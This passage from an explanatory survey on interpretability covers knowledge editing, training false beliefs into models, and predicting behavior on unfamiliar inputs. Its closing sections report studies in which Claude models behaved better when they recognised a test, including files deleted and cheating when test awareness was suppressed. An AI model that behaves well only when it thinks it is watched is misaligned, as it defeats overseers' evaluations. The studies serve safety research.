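The random controls make it very unlikely that these results come from general disruption. However, the success rates overstate the evidence for reasoning in steps. For each pair, the experimenters tried editing the features for the city, the state, the capital and every combination of these, and searched for an edit strength that worked. A pair counted as a success if any attempt produced the target answer. Replacing the features for "Austin" with those for "Sacramento" changes the answer directly, and only edits to the city or state require the model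 to find the new capital. To test whether the model reasons through the state, the relevant figure would be the success rate for edits to the state alone.

### Rewriting a stored fact

The Texas swap affects one run of the model, whereas knowledge editing changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer in every later run. Many methods treat an MLP layer as an associative memory, as Bau and colleagues did when they replaced domes with trees in the church generator. The editor supplies a subject, a relation and a new object, such as Prince, sibling and a new name.

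Cohen and colleagues use the term "ripple effect" for the other facts that should change when one fact is edited. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 5,000 edits and six kinds of test. In one example, the edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince.

| What the test checks | Expected result after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical implications | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
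| Facts about the new sibling | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Facts that lead to Prince | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
| Other names | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Other relations | Prince's mother stays the same |

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five language models. The methods usually changed the intended fact but did poorly on most of the ripple tests. Larger models did better, while edits to well-known people and places led to more logical errors. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing weights, gave the best results. This suggests that the models could often work out the consequences of a new fact, but that the weight edits did not make it available where that reasoning takes place.

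*RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that questions combining two facts were the hardest, and that performance fell further as the number of steps increased. The location of the edit may explain this. To change who Prince's sibling is, a method might change the output of a middle layer when the prompt contains the name "Prince". A question about the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records does not contain that name, and the model may identify the founder only after the edited layer. It would then still answer based on the old sibling.

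*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that the spread of an edit depends on how the model stores facts, and not only on logic. Let L₁ and L₂ be the model's losses on two facts, where a lower loss means a higher probability for the fact. A small training step of size η that teaches the first fact changes the loss on the second by approximately

ΔL₂ ≈ −η ∇L₁ · ∇L₂

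The gradients ∇L₁ and ∇L₂ describe how each loss changes with the weights. If they point in similar directions, learning the first fact also makes the second more likely. Suppose the edited fact has the gradient (1, 0), one of its consequences has (0, 1), and its negation has (0.9, 0.1). Learning the fact then leaves the consequence's likelihood unchanged but raises the negation's almost as much as the fact's own. The study found that gradient similarity in real models strongly indicated which facts an edit would affect, including logically unrelated and contradictory ones. An edit can therefore change many other answers without the model enforcing any rule that connects them.

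Newer methods update more of the facts that follow from an edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports an average score 9.4% higher than the best earlier method on questions that combine two to four facts, with the largest gain (15.8%) on four-fact questions. But the method is also given the other facts in the chain that have to change, so the model does not have to infer them. The score also requires only that the new answer be more likely than the old one, even if a third answer is more likely than both. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests another kind of language model, which generates text by gradually filling in masked words. It reports accuracies of 33% and 50% on logical implications, based on only nine and eight successfully edited facts.

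### Training a false fact into a model

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false fact: a persuasive prompt, a direct edit of the weights, and training on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the fact were true. One of the 24 false facts was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A second language model classified each response as consistent with the false fact or the true one.

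Both prompting and document training affected these indirect answers. The direct edits did poorly and often changed only one aspect or consequence of the fact. When another model argued against the false fact over several turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the trained model usually maintained it.

The documents came from a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true. That description included some of the fact's implications, so the model may have learned these from the documents instead of deriving them. Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents carried over to indirect questions better than training on paraphrases of the description, a result that fits either explanation. The results for code are better evidence that the model can apply the fact in a new setting, because code differs so much from the training documents.

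Facts that contradict basic science were harder to establish. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, and the change also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it could identify the claim as false. The model's other knowledge thus overrode the new law in some contexts but not in others, which would not happen if the model relied on a single world model with consistent laws of physics.

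*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) describes an attempt to combine the flexibility of prompting with the effect of training. The researchers marked off a block of the prompt for facts and trained a model on documents that assume those facts are true, so that it would accept new facts placed there. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but under sustained disagreement the model abandoned the facts more readily than models trained on each fact separately.

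### Maps that a model builds but does not use

A model can also form an accurate representation from the prompt and then fail to use it in a new task. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid, or to points along a line. They gave four open models, three versions of Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2, a long list of words produced by moving randomly between neighboring positions. As the list grew, words that were close on the grid came to have similar activations. One measure of this is

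E = Σ_neighbors ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ_all pairs ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i. The value of E falls as neighboring words become more similar relative to all the words.

The models could usually continue the list with a valid neighbor. They were much less accurate when the same list appeared in a user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, even though only an instruction and some formatting tokens separated the list from the answer. The grid was equally clear in the activations in both cases.

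In a second test, the prompt gave the list and then several examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to another word. On the four-by-four grid, the open models reached about 40% accuracy for rules of one or two steps, and they generally did worse on other layouts. For one-step rules on a grid, choosing a random neighbor would be right about a third of the time. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so those models could often learn the rule itself. The grid was also less clear in the activations for the words in the examples than for the same words in the list.

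Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a context if it plays no causal role in the response. They did not edit the grid representation, so their evidence that it is inert comes from the drop in accuracy and the weaker representation in the examples. Wurgaft and colleagues did edit the representation of a similar five-by-five grid. When they moved the activations along the fitted surface, one coordinate of the model's predicted position changed smoothly while the other stayed nearly the same.

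The two findings are compatible, because Wurgaft and colleagues edited the last word of the list, where the model only had to continue it. A model can use the grid to continue the list and still fail to use it for a new rule. This may be partly due to the order of the layers. If the grid becomes clear only in late layers, early layers at later tokens cannot read it, because attention at each layer reads activations from the same depth. Lepori and colleagues suggest making the information available to earlier layers. Copying the late activations for the listed words into an earlier layer would test this directly.

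They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Some did fairly well with words on a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. When given explicit coordinates, both Gemini models solved almost every case. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these scores do not show what current systems can do. The comparison with explicit coordinates still separates the ability to apply a rule from the ability to use a map inferred from examples.

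### Changed answers and enforced constraints

The beaker edit is the best evidence that a language model enforces a constraint, because it reduced actions that were impossible in the edited situation. Replacing Texas with California led the model to the new state's capital, but it did not make any combination of facts impossible. Steering spatial relations and weekdays only changed the model's answers. Direct edits to stored facts mostly do the same. Training on many documents also changes answers to related questions, but it does not make the model consistent.

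None of these experiments shows a language model suppressing an inserted feature that doesn't fit its context, as the church generator did. A researcher could test for this with a story in which one character stands at a locked door and another has just left the country. The feature for "has the key" would be inserted into the activations for each character in turn, at the same strength. If the model then wrote that the first character unlocked the door but never that the second did, its later layers would be taking into account where a person must be to open a door. If both characters unlocked it, the inserted feature would have overridden the situation.

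## Predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs

If a language model passed the locked-door test, a researcher would know that its later layers use a character's location. The researcher still could not be sure what the model would write in a story unlike its training data, because predicting this requires assumptions that the edit does not test.

### From an edit to a forecast

Suppose a network reads the log of a parking garage with 50 spaces and predicts whether the next car will enter or leave. No car can enter a full garage. Researchers find a direction in the activations for the number of parked cars. When they set the number to 50, the network stops predicting entries, and when they set it to 49, it predicts them again. The training logs contain up to 200 events, and the researchers forecast that the network will also respect the limit on logs of 1,000 events. That forecast needs four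 premises:

1. The network represents the number of parked cars.
2. Its predictions follow that number across the range of the edits.
3. It will compute the number correctly from the longer logs.
4. No other pathway will override the number.

The edits suggest that the network represents how full the garage is, but the direction might instead represent something that usually accompanies a full garage, such as many entries in the past hour. Reading the direction on logs where the garage is full but no cars have entered recently would distinguish the two.

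The edits also cover a limited range. Suppose the barrier breaks and two extra cars squeeze in, bringing the total to 52. Under a general rule, the network would treat any number from 50 upward as full, while under a rule for exactly 50, it could predict another entry. An edit to 52 could show which rule the network uses, though it might create activations that the network never produces itself.

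The edits provide no evidence that the network will count correctly on longer logs. Suppose it counts correctly for 200 events and then misses one car in every 100 events. After 1,000 events it is eight cars short, so it represents a full garage as 42 cars and predicts an entry. Every edit would still succeed, because the researchers write the number 50 directly into the activations. In the earlier notation, an edit replaces part of the state f₁(x), so it tests only f₂, the step from state to prediction. The taxi network failed at f₁, which edits skip, when interference corrupted its position on an accurate map. The chess model that played legally on most excluded positions had an easier task, since its input showed the whole board.

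Researchers can test the count by running the unedited network on longer logs and reading the count with a probe. The probe might also fail on these logs, so they should then write the correct count into the network and check whether the prediction improves.

Another pathway can override a correct count. Suppose that on every training day, many cars enter a half-empty garage at 8 a.m., and the network learns to favor entries at that hour. A full garage lowers the score for an entry by 4, while the hour raises it by 5. If a concert fills the garage overnight, the network still predicts an entry at 8 a.m., even though it represents 50 cars. Edits would reveal this at 8 a.m. but not at noon.

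Even if each of the four premises has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only 66%. A forecast can also be right by luck, as when the taxi network confused two intersections that had the same legal turns.

### Testing whether the familiar mechanism produced the answer

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether a mechanism found on familiar prompts can predict which of a model's answers to unfamiliar prompts are correct. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on five tasks for which earlier research had identified at least part of the mechanism:

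- **Names:** give the name that appears only once in a sentence, as in the task with Mary and John.
- **Prices:** decide whether a price lies between two bounds.
- **Cities:** name the country of a city.
- **Exam questions:** answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers many subjects.
- **Refusal:** follow an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of the Harry Potter books.

Their main method is counterfactual simulation. In the cities task, the mechanism has one intermediate variable, the country. The researchers first locate it by patching activations between prompts that the model answers correctly. They then run the model on a new prompt and record its answer, say "Peru", together with its activations for the country. Next, they copy these activations into runs on k familiar prompts about other cities and count how often the answer becomes "Peru":

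score = (number of runs that now answer "Peru") / k

If 9 of 10 runs change to "Peru", the score is 0.9 and the method rates the original answer as probably correct. If only 3 change, something else in the new prompt probably helped produce the original answer, and the method rates that answer as doubtful.

This mostly tests whether another pathway has taken over. The method doesn't compare the represented country with the true one. If the model places Lima in Chile, the copied activations could produce "Chile" in every run, and the wrong answer would get a perfect score. The method therefore depends on wrong answers usually having a weak or missing country signal rather than a clear but false one. In the names task, Huang and colleagues allow the expected value to be calculated from the prompt, which would also detect a clear but false value, but anyone who can calculate the expected value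 already knows the right answer.

Value probing, which needs less computation, trains a linear classifier to predict the variable's value from the located activations, using only prompts the model answered correctly. The score for a new prompt is the probability of the most likely value. It might be 0.95 when the activations clearly match one country and 0.4 when they lie between several. A weakness is that a linear classifier can also assign a very high probability to a value when the activations are far beyond any it was trained on.

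Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common alternatives. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The other trains a probe to classify answers as right or wrong from the activations at the last token of the prompt, whether or not those activations affect the answer.

### Scores on altered prompts

The measure of success is AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On familiar prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 for names and 0.924 for cities. But the probe on the last token did better for prices (0.955 against 0.907) and refusal (0.940 against 0.919), and the model's confidence did slightly better on exam questions.

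The researchers created unfamiliar prompts by changing details that should not affect the answer. The table shows one change for each task, using the best version of the confidence score.

| Change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Prices: different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
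| Cities: labels in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Exam questions: misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Refusal: reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten such tests, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was large for names and prices, where researchers understand the mechanism well, and small for exam questions. The known mechanism for exam questions covers only how the model selects an option, not the law or algebra it needs to find the right one.

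Another experiment with cities varied how misleading the prompt was by changing the country of the two example cities listed before the city in question. The model was right 89% of the time with examples from Vietnam and 72% with examples from Suriname. The best confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.916 and 0.947 for all seven countries tested. A likely reason is that the examples draw the answer toward their own country. Copying only the country signal into other prompts leaves that influence behind, so counterfactual simulation can detect it.

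Activations that control an answer well do not always predict whether it is correct. Directions that gave better control over the answer generally predicted correctness better too, but this relationship disappeared once control was nearly perfect. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the variables in these activations easily whether or not its final answer is right. If so, a successful edit to such a variable would be weak evidence of the model's accuracy on new prompts.

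The scores can also make the method look more useful than it would be in practice, because half of the answers in each test set were wrong. Suppose a warning flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. When half of all answers are wrong, 90% of the flagged answers are wrong, but that share falls to 27% when only 4% of all answers are wrong.

The method can also score an answer only after the model has produced it, so it detects probable errors rather than forecasting behavior. Huang and colleagues do not know the model's training data, which probably contained plenty of Chinese names and foreign currencies, so they define "out of distribution" relative to the task's mechanism. The tests therefore show that the method works under distracting changes to a known task, but not that it works in situations that call for a new rule.

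### What robust behavior implies about causal knowledge

Theorists have approached the problem from the other direction, by proving what a system must know if it behaves well under unfamiliar conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision to maximize a known utility. They assume the following:

- A network of causes and effects describes the environment, including all common causes, and each variable has finitely many values.
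- The decision does not affect the environment.
- The best decision depends on how likely the environment's possible states are.
- The agent makes the best decision after any local intervention, or any random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, for example by fixing its value. The agent may know which change has occurred.

Under these assumptions, for almost all such tasks, the agent's decisions determine the causal links and joint probabilities of all the variables that affect the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases in which a variable changes the outcome without changing its expected utility. If the agent's expected utility always comes within δ of the best possible, its decisions still determine an approximate causal model. The model's error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be missing.

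A simple example illustrates the proof. Suppose carrying an umbrella costs 1 unit of utility and getting wet without one costs 4, so the best agent takes an umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds 25%. A researcher forces rain with probability p and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is r, the new chance is

p + (1 − p)r

If the agent starts taking the umbrella when p passes 0.0625, then r must be 0.2. The point at which the decision changes therefore reveals a probability that the agent never stated. The proof recovers the whole causal model from many such points.

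### What pursuing many goals implies

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that act repeatedly and change their environment. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

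The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

An agent's choice within an either-or goal can reveal a probability. Suppose a door sometimes opens when the agent pushes it, and the agent can aim for it to open either at most r times in ten pushes or more than r times. If a perfect agent chooses "more than 6" over "at most 6", but "at most 7" over "more than 7", the door opens on roughly 70% of pushes.

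The formula allows large relative errors for rare transitions. With n = 51 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.11 for a transition with probability 0.5. For a transition with probability 0.001, the limit is 0.007, which is seven times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the conditions without encoding much information about rare transitions, which matter most in unfamiliar situations.

Real agents rarely satisfy such strict conditions, so Richens and colleagues also tested an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for it. A simplified version of their procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agent learned to reach longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*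 (2026) extends the theorem to randomness and to settings in which the agent sees only part of the situation.

### Why the theorems do not validate a particular network

Neither theorem shows that a given network has the right rules. Both assume an agent that performs well across a very large set of changes or goals. Someone forecasting a network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs doesn't yet know whether it performs well on them, so using either theorem to argue that it has the right rules, and will therefore perform well, would be circular.

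Many of the networks that researchers have edited are also not the kind of agent the theorem requires. Othello-GPT predicts legal moves without pursuing a goal. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent reveals nothing about the transition probabilities if its goals concern only the state right after its first action. The theorem therefore might not apply to a network that always makes a legal next move.

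When the conditions hold, the theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a world model. It does not show that the agent plans with such a model or that an editable version exists in its activations. The theorem is more useful in reverse, because if the model reconstructed from a network's choices has a larger error than the formula allows, the network must fall short on at least one of the goals.

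The two papers also differ on what edits can establish. Richens and Everitt regard the Othello edits as a sign that the network uses something much like a causal model. Richens and colleagues warn that such arguments may be circular, because a network that responds correctly to every intervention must already have a causal model. That objection applies to anyone who assumes the correct responses. The Othello experimenters measured the network's responses to 2,000 edits, so only someone who extends the result to untested edits or inputs is making that assumption.

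### Suppressing a representation of being tested

Developers already use interventions to predict how a model will behave outside tests. A language model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a 2025 report on that model's abilities and safety, describes an attempt to measure this difference by suppressing the model's internal representation of being in a test.

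The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent a test. Ten came from sparse autoencoders and had labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real scenario. They pushed the activations away from one direction at a time, at every token.

The main evaluation gave the model an opportunity to act unethically in 100 invented scenarios, for example by deleting incriminating files while nobody was logging its actions. Without an edit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said in over 80% of cases that the situation looked like a test, and it never acted unethically. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention a test significantly less often. The share of unethical actions was zero or between 1% and 5% for most directions, and at most 8–9% for any direction.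 Ten random features of equal size produced no unethical actions.

The random edits make it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would cause misconduct. However, their size matched only that of the autoencoder features. The directions from paired prompts had different sizes, so their effects lack an equally good control.

The results also varied with the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, or only one or a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. An earlier version of the model reacted more strongly, and some edits to it produced more misconduct than the older Claude Sonnet 4 showed without edits (about 11% in the main scenarios). Anthropic concludes that the model's good conduct comes partly from awareness of being tested and partly from other improvements during training.

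Anthropic cautions that the edits may have had side effects. The researchers adjusted the strength of the edits by hand and excluded garbled responses. A direction might represent both tests and ethical behavior, in which case suppressing it would weaken both. In one example, the edited model deleted incriminating files without discussing the deletion in its response. The unedited model usually discusses its misconduct, so the edit may simply have impaired the model's reasoning. Even if the representation of tests does promote good conduct, the model is not necessarily being strategically deceptive, because recognizing a test might just remind it of its ethical principles.

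To test whether the features matter without edits, the researchers examined 1,000 responses from the earlier version. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features distinguished misaligned from aligned behavior only slightly better than chance, so they explain a small part of the natural variation.

The highest rate of 8–9% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the edit imposes the state "this is not a test" while the text still describes an obviously suspicious scenario. In real use, the model has to infer from the situation whether it is being tested, and it may sometimes wrongly infer that it is. Real situations also differ from invented ones in ways that no edit to this representation would reproduce.

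### Newer Claude models

*Evaluation Awareness* summarizes the suppression experiment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that suppressing such directions made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. A single figure for the effect of test awareness would hide this difference, since a forecast about one kind of misconduct may not hold for another.

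In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested and did not always express it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, a judging model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The forum contributor cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little or no indication of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behavior. The 43% figure shows how often awareness seems to influence a choice, but readers need to know whether the choice would have been worse without it.

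Changing the prompt is a simpler way to study the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum contributor peralice (2026) added a line to a programming task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. With the added line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from one added line in one scenario.

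In this experiment the model has to interpret the line, a step that an activation edit skips. But the line might also remind the model to behave well, whether or not it changes the model's representation of being tested. Adding evidence of a test also can't show how the model behaves when it is confident it isn't being tested.

Researchers could check the suppression method on a model whose behavior outside tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently during evaluation. If suppressing such a model's representation of a test made it behave as it does outside tests, and random edits did not, the method would have passed a direct check. The result might still not carry over to a model that learned to act differently without being deliberately trained to.
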